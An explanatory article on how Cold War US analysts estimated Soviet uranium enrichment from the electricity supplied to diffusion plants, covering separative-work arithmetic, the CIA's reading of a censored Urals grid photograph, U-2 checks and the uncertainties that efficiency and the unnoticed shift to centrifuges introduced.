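# Estimating Soviet uranium enrichment from electricity use, the missed switch to centrifuges, and energy-based estimates of Chinese AI compute

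## Why does enriching uranium show up in electricity use?

Uranium enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 above its natural level of about 0.7 percent. Most nuclear power stations need enriched uranium for fuel, and uranium bombs need it enriched much further. During the Cold War, US analysts used the electricity consumption of Soviet enrichment plants to estimate how much enriched uranium they produced. The analysts assumed that the plants used gaseous diffusion, which takes a great deal of power. From the 1960s the Soviet Union moved to gas centrifuges, which do the same job with a small fraction of the electricity, and US intelligence did not detect the change at the time. Some present-day estimates of China's computing capacity for artificial intelligence (AI) also start from electricity, and they face a similar problem because the efficiency of the chips is uncertain.

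Isotopes are forms of an element whose atoms differ in weight. Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, but uranium-235 is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use uranium that is 3 to 5 percent uranium-235. Uranium with at least 20 percent is called highly enriched uranium (HEU), and weapons usually use HEU with about 90 percent. Makhijani, Chalmers and Smith (2004) estimate in *Uranium Enrichment* that the Hiroshima bomb contained roughly 60 kilograms of HEU and that a modern uranium bomb needs 20 to 25, so a tonne is enough for 40 to 50 modern bombs.

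That is why Washington wanted to know the Soviet output. The stocks of HEU and plutonium, the other bomb material, together limited how many warheads Moscow could build. American inspectors had no access to the plants, but analysts could study the power supply from outside, and in a diffusion plant electricity use and output are closely tied.

### Gaseous diffusion

Isotopes of an element behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so the main enrichment methods rely on their small difference in weight. Plants first turn the uranium into uranium hexafluoride, which is easy to keep as a gas. Fluorine has only one stable isotope, so any difference in weight between molecules of the gas comes from the uranium. A molecule with uranium-235 weighs 349 atomic mass units and one with uranium-238 weighs 352.

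At a given temperature, both kinds of molecule have the same average kinetic energy, ½mv², so the lighter ones move faster on average, by a factor of √(352/349), or 1.0043. *Enrichment processes*, a technical chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes how a diffusion plant uses this 0.43 percent difference.

The gas enters a vessel at between a third and half of atmospheric pressure. The vessel contains bundles of tubes whose porous walls form the barrier. The pores are around 25 nanometres across, narrower than the distance a molecule usually travels between collisions, so molecules tend to pass through without colliding with each other and evening out their speeds. Faster molecules reach the pores more often, so the gas that gets through is very slightly richer in uranium-235. About half of the gas gets through, and the rest returns to an earlier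 stage.

The electricity powers compressors. The enriched half of the gas loses pressure when it crosses a barrier, and a compressor has to restore that pressure. Compression heats the gas, so a heat exchanger has to cool it before it reaches the next barrier, and most of the energy the compressor puts in leaves the plant as waste heat. The next stage repeats this sequence.

One pass multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 1.0043. The gas loses lighter molecules as it moves along the tubes, which cuts the gain by about a third, and SIPRI assumes that a real barrier delivers about 70 percent of what remains. Each stage therefore multiplies the ratio by about 1.0021. The ratio is 0.0072 in natural uranium and 9 in 90 percent HEU, roughly 1,260 times higher, so enriching to that level takes ln(1,260) ÷ ln(1.0021), or about 3,400 stages. About 400 more stages, below the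 point where natural uranium enters, strip uranium-235 out of the waste. This rough count fits SIPRI's figure of over 3,500 stages for weapon-grade uranium. Such a plant also has to run for at least a year before the top of the chain settles at the intended enrichment.

Half the gas goes back at every stage, so the compressors move the same uranium many times. SIPRI's estimates for a large plant making reactor fuel enriched to 3 percent imply that the compressors move about two million kilograms of uranium, summed over all the stages, for each kilogram of product.

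Enriching uranium by diffusion takes a lot of electricity. Mahrenholz and Quasebarth (1983), in *Uranium Enrichment*, a paper for the US Congressional Budget Office, reported that the three American diffusion plants drew 6,000 megawatts, about 1 percent of the country's generating capacity, and that electricity made up about 85 percent of the cost of the process. According to the CIA's *Nuclear Energy* (1977), a large diffusion plant then under construction in southern France was to have four 900-megawatt nuclear reactors of its own. A load that large is hard to hide, and so is the cooling system that goes with it.

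### Gas centrifuges

A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas at very high speed in a thin-walled cylinder called the rotor. The rotation presses the gas against the wall, and the heavier molecules concentrate there slightly more than the lighter ones. In the simplest case, the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 is higher at the centre than at the wall by a factor of exp(ΔM·v²/2RT), where ΔM is the difference in molar mass (0.003 kilograms per mole), v is the speed of the wall, R is the gas constant and T is the absolute temperature.

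SIPRI calculates the separation factor for a hypothetical rotor with a radius of 10 centimetres, turning 800 times a second. Its wall moves at about 500 metres per second, the force on the gas is more than 250,000 times gravity, and the factor comes to 1.147. The walls of early aluminium rotors reached about 350 metres per second, which gives a factor of roughly 1.07, still far higher than a diffusion barrier can achieve.

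Nearly all the gas sits close to the wall, so a plant cannot just draw off the enriched part at the centre. Designers set up a slow circulation along the length of the rotor, with the inner layer of gas flowing one way and the outer layer the other, so that the small radial difference builds up from end to end. Aalbergsjø (2009), in *Uranium enrichment technologies*, puts the resulting factor between a centrifuge's enriched and depleted streams at about 1.5. Around 40 centrifuge stages can then replace some 3,800 diffusion stages, by the arithmetic used above for diffusion. A plant still needs thousands of centrifuges, because each handles very little gas and a stage consists of many working side by side.

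Centrifuges use less power than diffusion plants for two main reasons. First, the rotor spins in a vacuum, with a magnetic bearing at the top and a needle bearing at the bottom, so there is little friction and the motor only has to maintain the speed. Second, the small fixed tubes that scoop gas out of the spinning rotor create enough pressure to extract both streams without compressors. This largely eliminates compression, which uses most of the electricity in a diffusion plant.

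American engineers had worked on centrifuges during the Second World War, but the machines kept breaking down. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, stopped the work, and, as the National Security Archive recounts, the project turned to diffusion, which was more expensive but more certain to work. The United States then made nearly all its enriched uranium by diffusion. By the late 1950s, the centrifuge's main mechanical problems, especially vibration, had been solved.

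### Separative work

The industry measures enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which depend only on the uranium that goes into a plant and the uranium that comes out, so the same unit works for diffusion and centrifuge plants. Kilograms of product would be a poor measure because a kilogram of bomb material takes far more enriching than a kilogram of reactor fuel.

Every plant takes in a quantity of feed, F, and splits it into a product, P, and a depleted remainder, the tails, T. Write x_f, x_p and x_t for the share of uranium-235 in each. The last of these is the tails assay. No uranium disappears on the way, so two balances must hold:

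F = P + T

F·x_f = P·x_p + T·x_t

Together they fix how much feed a kilogram of product requires: F/P = (x_p − x_t) ÷ (x_f − x_t). The separative work is then

SWU = P·V(x_p) + T·V(x_t) − F·V(x_f)

with all quantities in kilograms and with the value function

V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln(x/(1 − x)).

*Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment* (Glaser, 2008) derives the shape of V from the requirement that a machine's separative power be the same whatever mixture passes through it. V is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises towards either pure isotope. A plant's separative work therefore includes removing uranium-235 from the waste as well as enriching the product.

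Producing one kilogram of 90 percent HEU from natural uranium (0.71 percent) at a tails assay of 0.3 percent takes (0.90 − 0.003) ÷ (0.0071 − 0.003), or 218.8 kilograms of feed, and leaves 217.8 kilograms of tails. The value function is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.870 for the feed. Multiplying each value by its mass, then adding the product and tails and subtracting the feed, gives 1.76 + 1,256.88 − 1,065.54, or about 193 SWU. Makhijani and colleagues get the same figure.

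The separative work required also depends on the tails assay, the share of uranium-235 left in the waste. At 0.2 percent, the same kilogram needs nearly 228 SWU but only about 176 kilograms of natural uranium. An operator with plenty of ore and little enrichment capacity will leave more uranium-235 in the waste, while one short of ore will leave less. Outsiders have to guess which assay an operator chose. Podvig (2011), in *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia*, assumes 0.3 percent for Soviet diffusion plants and 0.25 percent for centrifuges, and treats the choice as one of the main uncertainties in the HEU total.

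About two-thirds of the separative work needed to make a kilogram of HEU goes into enriching uranium from 0.7 to 3.6 percent U-235, because the early stages have to process over 200 kilograms of material and the late ones only a small remnant. A plant that makes reactor fuel therefore does much the same work as one that makes bomb material, and one cannot tell from a total in SWU which of the two a plant produced.

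### From kilowatt-hours to uranium

A plant's specific energy, in kilowatt-hours (kWh) per SWU, links enrichment to electricity use. The formula does not include electricity, and specific energy is a separate, empirical number.

Published figures for mature diffusion plants are similar. Makhijani and colleagues give 2,400 to 2,500 kWh per SWU, SIPRI gives 2,300 to 3,000, and Platov (2025), in *Uranium Enrichment*, a lecture from the Russian exporter TENEX, says up to 3,000. The CIA expected the upgraded American plants to produce 27 million SWU a year on 7,000 megawatts, which is about 2,270 kWh per SWU if they ran all year. Aalbergsjø notes that diffusion at first took more than ten times as much electricity, and that about ten years of development brought the figure down, so 2,500 could also be badly wrong for a young diffusion plant.

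Figures for centrifuges' electricity use vary more, largely because the machines kept improving. In 1977 the CIA put it at around one-tenth of diffusion's, and in 1983 Mahrenholz and Quasebarth put it at 5 percent. Aalbergsjø cites 100 to 300 kWh per SWU from 1983 and 50 from 2008. Makhijani and colleagues give 50 to 60.

Evidence on the energy use of Soviet centrifuges comes from comparisons with diffusion. Alexander Chernov, an official of the Soviet agency that sold enrichment abroad, told an industry meeting in 1989 that centrifuges used twenty to thirty times less energy than diffusion, according to *Soviet centrifuge enrichment*, an article in a nuclear trade monthly. Bukharin (2004), in *Understanding Russia's Uranium Enrichment Complex*, writes that the switch cut the electricity used for enrichment by an order of magnitude while capacity rose two to three times. Together, those changes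 also imply that electricity use per unit of enrichment fell by a factor of twenty to thirty, though both accounts may rest on the same Soviet data. If Soviet diffusion used about 2,500 kWh per SWU, Soviet centrifuges of the 1980s used roughly 80 to 125 kWh.

The first industrial centrifuges probably used more electricity per SWU than later ones, because each did little separative work over which to spread its friction losses. Glaser gives the output of an early centrifuge of the type named after Gernot Zippe, who worked on the Soviet programme, as 0.44 SWU a year, against 40 for a European model of the 1990s. Platov says that the output of a Russian centrifuge has grown 25-fold since the first generation.

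With a specific energy in hand, the estimate is one division:

output in SWU = electricity used ÷ specific energy

Some analysts prefer to multiply electricity use by a conversion factor, the output assumed for each unit of electricity. This factor is the reciprocal of the electricity used per SWU. At 2,500 kWh per SWU, one megawatt-hour produces 0.4 SWU.

Suppose a diffusion plant draws 1,000 megawatts all year. Over 8,760 hours, it uses 8.76 billion kWh. At 2,500 kWh per SWU, that is enough for about 3.5 million SWU. A kilogram of 90 percent HEU takes 193 SWU, so the plant could make about 18 tonnes, enough for 700 to 900 modern bombs. The same amount of enrichment could instead supply fuel for about thirty large power reactors. Across SIPRI's range for diffusion's electricity use per SWU, the estimate varies from 2.9 to 3.8 million SWU, which is a tolerable error for an adversary's secret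 programme.

The table repeats the division as if the same plant held centrifuges, using three centrifuge figures. Its last column gives the power each technology would need to match the diffusion plant's output.

| Specific energy (kWh per SWU) | Output from 1,000 MW for a year (million SWU) | As 90 percent HEU (tonnes) | Power needed for 3.5 million SWU a year (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 (diffusion) | 3.5 | 18 | 1,000 |
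| 300 (centrifuge, high 1983 figure) | 29 | 151 | 120 |
| 100 (centrifuge, low 1983 figure) | 88 | 454 | 40 |
| 50 (modern centrifuge) | 175 | 908 | 20 |

Nobody would build the plant in the bottom row, because its 175 million SWU a year would be nearly three times the capacity of all the world's enrichment plants in 2025, which Platov puts at about 63 million. The last column shows a more realistic problem. A plant that replaces diffusion with modern centrifuges can maintain its output with 20 megawatts, a load that would not stand out at an industrial site. Anyone still dividing the plant's electricity use by 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU would mistake the drop in demand for a 98 percent cut in production.

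Electricity use can be misleading even when it hasn't fallen, if a site uses both diffusion and centrifuges. If 950 of the 1,000 megawatts go to diffusion and 50 go to centrifuges that need 100 kWh per SWU, the diffusion stages produce 3.3 million SWU and the centrifuges produce 4.4 million. An analyst who measures the power supply exactly but assumes it all goes to diffusion will report 3.5 million SWU, when the true figure is 7.7 million.

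## How did US analysts measure the electricity going to Soviet plants?

The CIA could not directly measure the electricity used at Soviet enrichment plants, so in the late 1950s it estimated the supply using two methods in parallel. Charles Reeves, who had once controlled the Boston area's electricity from a dispatching station, traced the flow of power in megawatts from generating stations along transmission lines to the plants. The agency's economic analysts worked in kilowatt-hours. They estimated how much electricity a region generated, subtracted what its ordinary users consumed, and attributed the remainder to the atomic sites. *The Decryption of a Picture*, a secret article by Reeves's colleague Henry Lowenhaupt that the CIA released in 1994, describes both methods and how Reeves applied his to the Urals.

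### Tracing and subtracting

To trace electricity through the grid to a plant, an analyst has to know which stations feed the plant, how many generators each station has and how large they are, which lines connect them and at what voltage, and who else draws power along the way. Power that flows into a junction has to flow out again, so with enough of this information an engineer can calculate what each line carries.

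The method suits a diffusion plant because the plant runs day and night at a nearly constant load, so analysts don't need to know its hourly demand. They will underestimate the plant's supply if their map omits a power line, and overestimate it if the map omits a town or factory that draws from the same line. The estimate also applies only to the date of the map.

The subtraction method requires statistics on the output of every power station in the region and the consumption of its factories, railways and households. Kilowatt-hours are the natural unit because most factories' demand rises and falls. The result is imprecise because it is a small difference between two large numbers. Suppose a region generates 40 billion kWh in a year and its ordinary users take 31 billion. The remaining 9 billion is about what a 1,000-megawatt plant would use. If each of the two totals could be wrong by 5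 percent, the remainder could be wrong by up to 3.55 billion kWh, or nearly 40 percent. The remainder also includes the consumption of any factory the analysts don't know about, most obviously an aluminium smelter, which draws a heavy, steady load much as a diffusion plant does.

According to Lowenhaupt, CIA managers doubted that either method, or even both together, would ever give reliable figures. Still, it made sense to try both, because an overlooked transmission line would distort only the first estimate and an overlooked smelter only the second. Agreement between the two would therefore be some evidence that they were right.

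### A censored photograph

Three atomic sites in the Urals mattered most. Novouralsk, which the CIA called Verkh-Neyvinsk, lay north of the city of Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg) and enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion. Ozersk, south of Sverdlovsk, made plutonium. The third, a closed site now called Lesnoy, was farther north, near the town of Nizhnyaya Tura, and the US government didn't know its purpose.

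The CIA had learned what Novouralsk did from German scientists who worked for the Soviet nuclear programme after the war. Former prisoners of war had heard of an enrichment plant only as "Kefirstadt", after the fermented milk that people drank there. Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* recounts that the scientists identified this place as Novouralsk after they returned to Germany in 1955. Analysts had taken a large power station at Nizhnyaya Tura, more than 100 miles north of Sverdlovsk, as a sign that the enrichment plant was there. They now guessed that transmission lines carried the station's power south.

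The guess was hard to check because the Soviet government kept the Urals power supply secret, had censors review everything published about it, and let foreigners visit only a few cities. The only serious studies of the whole network that the CIA had were two intelligence reports written for the German general staff in 1944.

In August 1958 Reeves showed Lowenhaupt a photograph of the Sverdlovsk office where dispatchers ran the Urals power system. It came from the July issue of *Ogonyok*, a popular illustrated magazine. A large schematic board on the office wall had rectangles joined by lines, and Reeves remarked, half teasing, that it might show the power feeds to the atomic sites. Lowenhaupt wanted to read the board at once, but Reeves pointed out the difficulties. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and someone had trimmed the edges of the picture. Reeves had never seen a Russian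 dispatching office, and he knew of nobody in America or Britain who could explain the symbols.

The two men argued on and off for days and came up with a list of questions: whether the board covered the whole Urals or only the area around Sverdlovsk, whether it included small local lines or just the main ones at 110 and 220 kilovolts, and which way was north.

The most important question was what the dots on the rectangles represented. Rectangles with many kinds of symbol probably stood for generating stations, and simpler ones probably stood for substations, where transformers reduce the voltage for local use. If the dots on a substation represented transformers, Reeves could estimate the power passing through it from the dots alone. If they represented switches, he would have to calculate the flow from the lines and the output of the generating stations, which was much more work.

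### Reading the board

The first station identified was the Kama hydroelectric station, near Perm. It was unusual in having 24 small generators, and a rectangle in the lower left corner of the photograph was long enough to hold them. Lowenhaupt objected that a meter hid the dots, so nobody could count them. But Reeves had recognised the station from the way the transmission lines joined the rectangle, which matched a diagram of Kama in a Soviet trade journal.

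Soviet publications had reported that two 220-kilovolt lines, built between 1955 and 1957, ran from Kama to South Substation, which served Sverdlovsk. There they met another 220-kilovolt line, which ran from the South Urals power station outside Chelyabinsk through the Shagol substation and the town of Kamensk. Reeves traced the same route on the board and named four more rectangles.

Reeves could now test his reading against what a British delegation had seen in 1957. The delegation had found eight turbogenerators (generators driven by steam turbines) at the South Urals station, and the rectangle he had picked out for it had eight of the relevant dots. He had found that rectangle by following the lines, not by looking for one with eight dots, so the match confirmed his reading. The rectangle he took for the Mid-Urals station, north of Sverdlovsk, had five, which was also the number the British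 had seen there. He could also tell from the layout that the board covered the Urals and neighbouring provinces, showed mostly 110- and 220-kilovolt lines, and had east at the top and south on the right.

Reeves took another three months to confirm every detail and two more to work out the implications. He later counted among his sources 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, four reports by visiting delegations, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war and about 25 photographs taken on the ground. Lowenhaupt thought this count might be low. A 1948 journal described a Moscow conference that had planned the expansion of power in the Urals. Reeves used the plan as a guide to what the Soviets later built, mostly for atomic purposes, and it proved to be a good one. A Soviet book published in late 1958 to celebrate forty years of electric power in the region included a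 diagram of the network in 1945. Reeves also found a copy of the *Ogonyok* picture that showed slightly more at the top. From it he inferred that Novouralsk had a 220-kilovolt substation, which he could not have detected from the first copy.

The table compares the generators on the board with what Reeves could learn elsewhere.

| Power station | Generators on the board | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
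| South Urals | 8 | 8, from the British visit and a journal diagram |
| Mid-Urals | 5 | 5, from the British visit |
| Nizhnyaya Tura | 9 | A mention of generator no. 9 in the anniversary book |
| Verkhniy Tagil | 5 | Press references to 6 or 7 |
| Argayash, near Ozersk | 7 | No count |

The evidence for Nizhnyaya Tura is a little weaker than a full count, since a generator numbered nine shows only that there were at least nine. At Verkhniy Tagil the numbers disagree. Reeves concluded that only five generators were running when the photo was taken, and used this to date it to between mid-1957 and July 1958. That is plausible for a station that was still growing, but in this case he was using the board to correct the press reports instead of checking the board against them.

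### Finding the missing lines

Reeves worked out the power supply from the generators, but he still had to find out where the power went. The cropped photograph left out the most important lines, which ran south from Nizhnyaya Tura.

He started from Sverdlovsk and worked outwards, plotting on a large map every transmission line that a former prisoner had reported or someone had photographed. He was sure which rectangle was South Substation, but he didn't know its real location to within 20 miles. None of his reports mentioned a 220-kilovolt line running north to south through Sverdlovsk, so he had to consider whether "South Substation" was a cover name for the substation that fed the enrichment plant north of the city. If it was, his whole account of the region's power flow would be wrong.

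Photographs from balloons showed where South Substation was. In the mid-1950s the United States had let balloons with cameras drift across the Soviet Union, and some were found long afterwards. One had photographed the strip cleared for the lines from Kama at a point west of Sverdlovsk and far south of their expected route. South Substation therefore lay well south of the city and couldn't be the plant's. This location also matched the published length of the line from there to Kamensk, 85 miles. A second balloon photograph showed the strip between South Substation and the town of Polevskoy. Reeves judged that it probably held two 110-kilovolt lines, based on the width of the gap in the trees.

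The northern lines were harder to trace. The Soviet technical press had reported two 220-kilovolt lines from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk", but the board showed only one reaching South Substation from the north. According to the anniversary book, the first line was 102 miles long and entered service in August 1951. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway from Nizhnyaya Tura and reached Novouralsk, well short of Sverdlovsk. He then checked other line lengths against press reports of the mileage built each quarter or year, and could account for all of them. Both lines from Nizhnyaya Tura ran to the enrichment plant at Novouralsk, and only one continued south.

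The last piece of evidence came from another balloon, recovered from the water in Iceland, whose photographs showed that the power lines bypassed Nizhniy Tagil, an industrial city between the two sites. Reeves concluded that the Nizhnyaya Tura power station existed to supply the unidentified site beside it and Novouralsk, so the guess about southbound power had been right.

With the map complete, Reeves counted seven 110-kilovolt lines and three 220-kilovolt lines serving Novouralsk. In April 1959 he estimated the plant's supply at 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 15 percent, about half of what the American enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, consumed. He estimated 150 megawatts, plus or minus 30 percent, for the plutonium reactor site at Ozersk, and thought Lesnoy used up to 100 megawatts. Lowenhaupt gives these results without the arithmetic, so readers cannot check how Reeves arrived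 at the margins of error.

These figures covered a single period, but to estimate a stockpile, the CIA also needed to know how much power the plants had used in earlier years. Reeves and the economic analysts spent another year reconstructing the electricity supply to the Urals sites from 1947 to 1957, so both methods contributed to a joint estimate.

### The check from the air

A U-2 spy plane flight tested Reeves's work within three months. According to the military historian John D. Gresham, Lowenhaupt's team had recommended the mission partly because of that work, and the pilot Marty Knutson flew north to the Urals on 9 July 1959. Clouds hid Ozersk, but Knutson photographed Novouralsk and Lesnoy.

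Reeves was right about the substations at Lesnoy, and those at Novouralsk looked much as he had deduced, though the magazine had cropped one of them out. The dots nearest the transmission lines proved to be switches. Counting them as transformers would have given Reeves a wrong answer, but he had worked from the lines and generating stations instead. After studying the U-2 photographs in detail, analysts concluded that his figure for Novouralsk was about 10 percent too high, which implies a true supply of roughly 900 megawatts, well within his margin of error.

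Gresham's claim that Reeves came within 10 percent of actual usage goes further than the evidence. Photographs can show transformers, lines, power stations and cooling equipment, but they can't show current, so analysts still have to judge how heavily the plant loads the equipment. Lowenhaupt was therefore comparing one estimate with a better-informed one, and the two may have shared some assumptions. He was also describing a project that he had himself urged Reeves to take on. Still, the photographs could easily have exposed errors such as a missing power station or a misplaced substation, and they didn't. Clouds prevented the same check on the figure for Ozersk.

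Photographs alone had been less helpful. Before the first U-2 flights over Soviet nuclear sites in August 1957, Lowenhaupt expected a good picture of an enrichment plant to reveal how much electricity and cooling water it used. He admits in *Mission to Birch Woods* that he had no idea how many months the interpretation would take. The Soviets had designed their plants independently, so the engineering was unfamiliar to American interpreters.

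In photographs from the flight over Seversk, the Siberian site that the CIA called Tomsk, interpreters identified four working diffusion buildings and a fifth under construction. They judged the enrichment plant to be about one-sixth the size of Oak Ridge, which drew some 2,000 megawatts. If power rose in proportion to size, Seversk would have needed around 330 megawatts. The photographs also showed a thermal power station on the site that was being extended. Its estimated capacity of 400 megawatts was roughly consistent with that figure. But the complex also contained reactors and processing plants, and it could draw on the regional grid, so the enrichment plant's actual use remained uncertain. Lowenhaupt also could not determine from photographs when each building had started work. Much of that information came in 1958 from a defector who had served there in a construction brigade.

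Reeves later helped improve the figures for generation at Seversk. In 1958 Soviet delegates at a Geneva conference showed a film of a new atomic power station "somewhere in Siberia", which American analysts matched to the reactor buildings in the U-2 photographs. As Lowenhaupt recounts in *Somewhere in Siberia*, Reeves searched Soviet engineering publications until he found the turbines from the film in a journal of November 1957. Each of the three turbines would produce 32 megawatts from 298 tonnes of steam an hour, for a total of about 100 megawatts. He and a colleague compared the pictures with the drawings bolt by bolt, then checked that the cooling towers and transformers were the right size. The Soviets had announced about the right electrical output but overstated the station's efficiency, giving 22 percent where the analysts estimated 14.

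### Satellites over the Urals

U-2 flights over the Soviet Union ended in May 1960, when a missile brought down Gary Powers near Sverdlovsk. Satellites, which covered far more ground, took over that summer. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* (1961) re-examined the Urals grid using both satellite and U-2 photographs. It also drew on Soviet publications and earlier intelligence, including a CIA study of June 1959 on the electricity available to the Urals atomic sites.

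The interpreters estimated that the region had 6,500 megawatts of generating capacity, excluding power received over a long-distance line from the Volga, and that the Soviets were building or planning another 3,500 to 4,000. They judged that the Verkhniy Tagil station, which had 800 megawatts of capacity and another 200 under construction, mainly served the Novouralsk diffusion plant. The 234-megawatt Mid-Urals station supplied both the plant and Sverdlovsk. The National Photographic Interpretation Center assigned six of the seven substations at Novouralsk to the plant and one to local industry. These findings are consistent with a plant load of around 1,000 megawatts, but a power station's capacity sets only an upper limit on how much power any one customer takes from it.

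The request for the study had included the question of whether significant new industries between Sverdlovsk and the town of Verkhniy Ufaley, to the south, could account for the large power capacity in the area. If interpreters had found a big smelter there, the economic analysts would have had to subtract its consumption from the remainder they attributed to atomic sites. The interpreters found nothing and called the search "fruitless".

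The analysts could search only where the sky was clear, which weakens that result. Heavy cloud left only a few openings between Sverdlovsk and Chelyabinsk and covered the whole stretch between Nizhnyaya Tura and Novouralsk. Elsewhere, they traced two probable 110-kilovolt lines into a clouded area near the town of Arti but could not identify any customer large enough to need them. The search gave no reason to lower the estimate for the atomic sites, but it didn't rule out that ordinary customers used some of the power.

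Satellite pictures filled gaps in the map. They showed a 170-megawatt hydroelectric station on the Ufa river, several substations, including two important ones at Zlatoust, and newly electrified railways, another group of ordinary users whose consumption analysts had to subtract. The map still had some errors, and in August 1961 the centre corrected one for a line east of Beloyarsk. The map had marked it as 400 (500) kilovolts, but it was actually a planned 220-kilovolt line. A line at the higher voltage can carry several times as much power, so such an error could considerably affect estimates of the flow.

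By May 1965, US intelligence agencies considered their estimates of the power entering the Soviet diffusion plants reasonably accurate, thanks to overhead photography and analysis of the grid. They were much less sure how efficiently the plants used that power. Bukharin, in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, cites these judgements from that month's National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' agreed written assessment of the Soviet atomic programme.

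## How did they turn electricity into an estimate of uranium-235?

After estimating how much electricity reached a Soviet diffusion plant, US analysts converted that figure into separative work, and then converted the separative work into kilograms of weapon-grade uranium. To estimate the stockpile, they had to do this for every plant and every year since its first building started operating. They had very little evidence about how efficiently the plants used their power.

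As a formula, a plant's yearly output in kilograms is

output = P × 8,760 × s ÷ (e × w)

where P is the power supplied to the site in kilowatts, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and s is the share of that power that reaches the diffusion stages. The specific energy is e, and w is the separative work per kilogram of product, which depends on the tails assay.

A plant that uses 1,000 megawatts for diffusion at 2,500 kWh per SWU, with a tails assay of 0.3 percent, makes 18.2 tonnes of 90 percent HEU a year. A 10 percent error in P or s changes that estimate by 10 percent. If e is twice the assumed figure, the plant makes half the estimated amount.

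### Proportional to power

Lowenhaupt's central assumption is that a plant's output of fissionable material is "directly proportional to the amount of power it consumes". This is a fair approximation for diffusion, because a plant with twice as many identical production lines draws twice the power and does twice the separative work.

Novouralsk drew about half as much power as Oak Ridge, but an analyst can infer that it made about half as much uranium-235 only if both plants got the same separative work out of a kilowatt-hour. Assuming proportionality doesn't establish the amount of separative work per kilowatt-hour, which can change even within a single plant when engineers install better barriers or compressors.

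US agencies had reason to be careful about borrowing American figures. The CIA's National Intelligence Estimate of February 1954, *The Soviet Atomic Energy Program to Mid-1957*, noted that Soviet atomic practice in a number of cases did not follow that of the United States, Britain or Canada. The agencies also assumed that the plants used diffusion. In 1964 they judged significant production by centrifuge unlikely, so they had no reason to use a centrifuge's specific energy for any part of the supply.

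### Why efficiency was so hard to judge

The efficiency of a diffusion plant depends heavily on its barriers. If a stage splits its gas in half and raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in the enriched half by a small fraction g, it does ½g² SWU for each kilogram of uranium that enters it.

SIPRI's assumptions give a g of about 0.0021. Half of g squared is 2.2 millionths, so the plant has to push about 450,000 kilograms of uranium through its stages for each SWU, counting every pass. This agrees with SIPRI's figure of two million kilograms for each kilogram of 3 percent reactor fuel, which takes about 4.3 SWU at a tails assay of 0.2 percent.

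Since g is squared, modest differences between barriers have large effects. A barrier that delivers 50 percent of the theoretical gain, instead of the 70 percent that SIPRI assumes, lowers g to 0.0015, and the plant must move almost 900,000 kilograms per SWU. If the pressures are the same, it uses about twice as much electricity per SWU. Two plants that differ only in these barriers could have identical buildings, power lines and cooling systems, but one would make about half as much uranium-235 as the other.

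Aerial photographs therefore could not settle the question. Bukharin explains that analysts needed detailed knowledge of Soviet diffusion technology and plant operations, which they could not get by watching from a distance. The returning German scientists knew only part of the programme, because Moscow had tried to keep them out of work directly related to weapons production. It also held them for a two-year cooling-off period before they went home.

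A leaked production figure would have let analysts divide a plant's known electricity use by its output to find the electricity used per unit. The Soviet authorities guarded such figures especially closely. Mikhail Gladyshev, a former chief engineer at the plutonium plant in Ozersk, recalled that only the director knew the production plans and that staff prepared all the documents in single copies. If the enrichment plants followed similar rules, even a well-placed engineer at one of them might not have known its total output.

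Analysts also had evidence from Soviet nuclear tests. American laboratories studied the radioactive debris from explosions in the atmosphere and could work out which materials a device contained and how efficiently it used them. Uranium-235 in a device proved that the Soviets could enrich uranium, but analysts couldn't tell from the debris how much more the Soviets had in store.

The obvious fallback was the figure for mature American plants, roughly 2,500 kWh per SWU. Soviet diffusion plants could hardly have used much less electricity per SWU than that, but they could have used a good deal more, especially in their early years.

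A stockpile estimate must also account for changes in a plant's efficiency over time. Suppose a plant draws constant power for ten years while its specific energy falls steadily from 5,000 to 2,500 kWh per SWU. Even an analyst who knows the final figure exactly will overstate the plant's total output by 44 percent if they apply that figure to all ten years.

### Tails, other users and start dates

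The tails assay matters less. At 0.2 percent, the 1,000-megawatt plant makes 15.4 tonnes a year, compared with 18.2 at 0.3 percent. At 0.4 percent, where a kilogram of HEU takes about 171 SWU, it makes 20.5 tonnes. If the true assay were between 0.2 and 0.4 percent, an analyst who guessed 0.3 percent would be wrong by at most about 15 percent. Podvig considers a narrower range for the Soviet plants, an average of 0.25 to 0.3 percent, and puts the resulting uncertainty in HEU production at about ±5 percent.

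US analysts had some indirect evidence about the tails, because they estimated how much natural uranium the Soviets obtained, and an operator's choice of tails depends partly on how plentiful natural uranium is. In 1954 the agencies estimated that East Germany alone had supplied between 10,000 and 15,000 tons of uranium by the end of 1953, and thought other sources might have supplied as much. Much of it came from ores so poor that only a vast amount of hand sorting could explain the output.

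Uranium soon seemed less scarce. *The Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023) is an archive's summary of a US estimate, apparently the 1961 one, judging by its dates. According to that estimate, the Soviet Union had obtained about 130,000 tonnes of uranium by the end of 1960, more than it needed to produce bomb materials, and by mid-1961 had produced uranium-235 equivalent to 76 tonnes of weapon-grade material. Producing that much with a tails assay of 0.3 percent would have taken about 16,600 tonnes of natural uranium.

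Plutonium reactors needed uranium too, but the surplus suggests that the enrichment plants had enough uranium to run at a fairly high tails assay. This argument is based on incentives, and Soviet planners may have chosen the tails assay for other reasons.

Analysts had to separate the plant's power use from that of its neighbours to find the share that reached the diffusion stages. This was easier at Novouralsk, where only one substation appeared to serve local industry, than at Seversk, where reactors and chemical plants shared the site. If 10 percent of a 1,000-megawatt supply goes to other users, yearly output falls from 18.2 to 16.3 tonnes.

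Analysts also have to make sure that the share and the specific energy cover the same equipment. Some figures for specific energy cover a whole plant, including its cooling pumps, and others could cover only the compressors. Anyone who subtracts the pumps' electricity from the power supply and then divides by a whole-plant figure has subtracted it twice.

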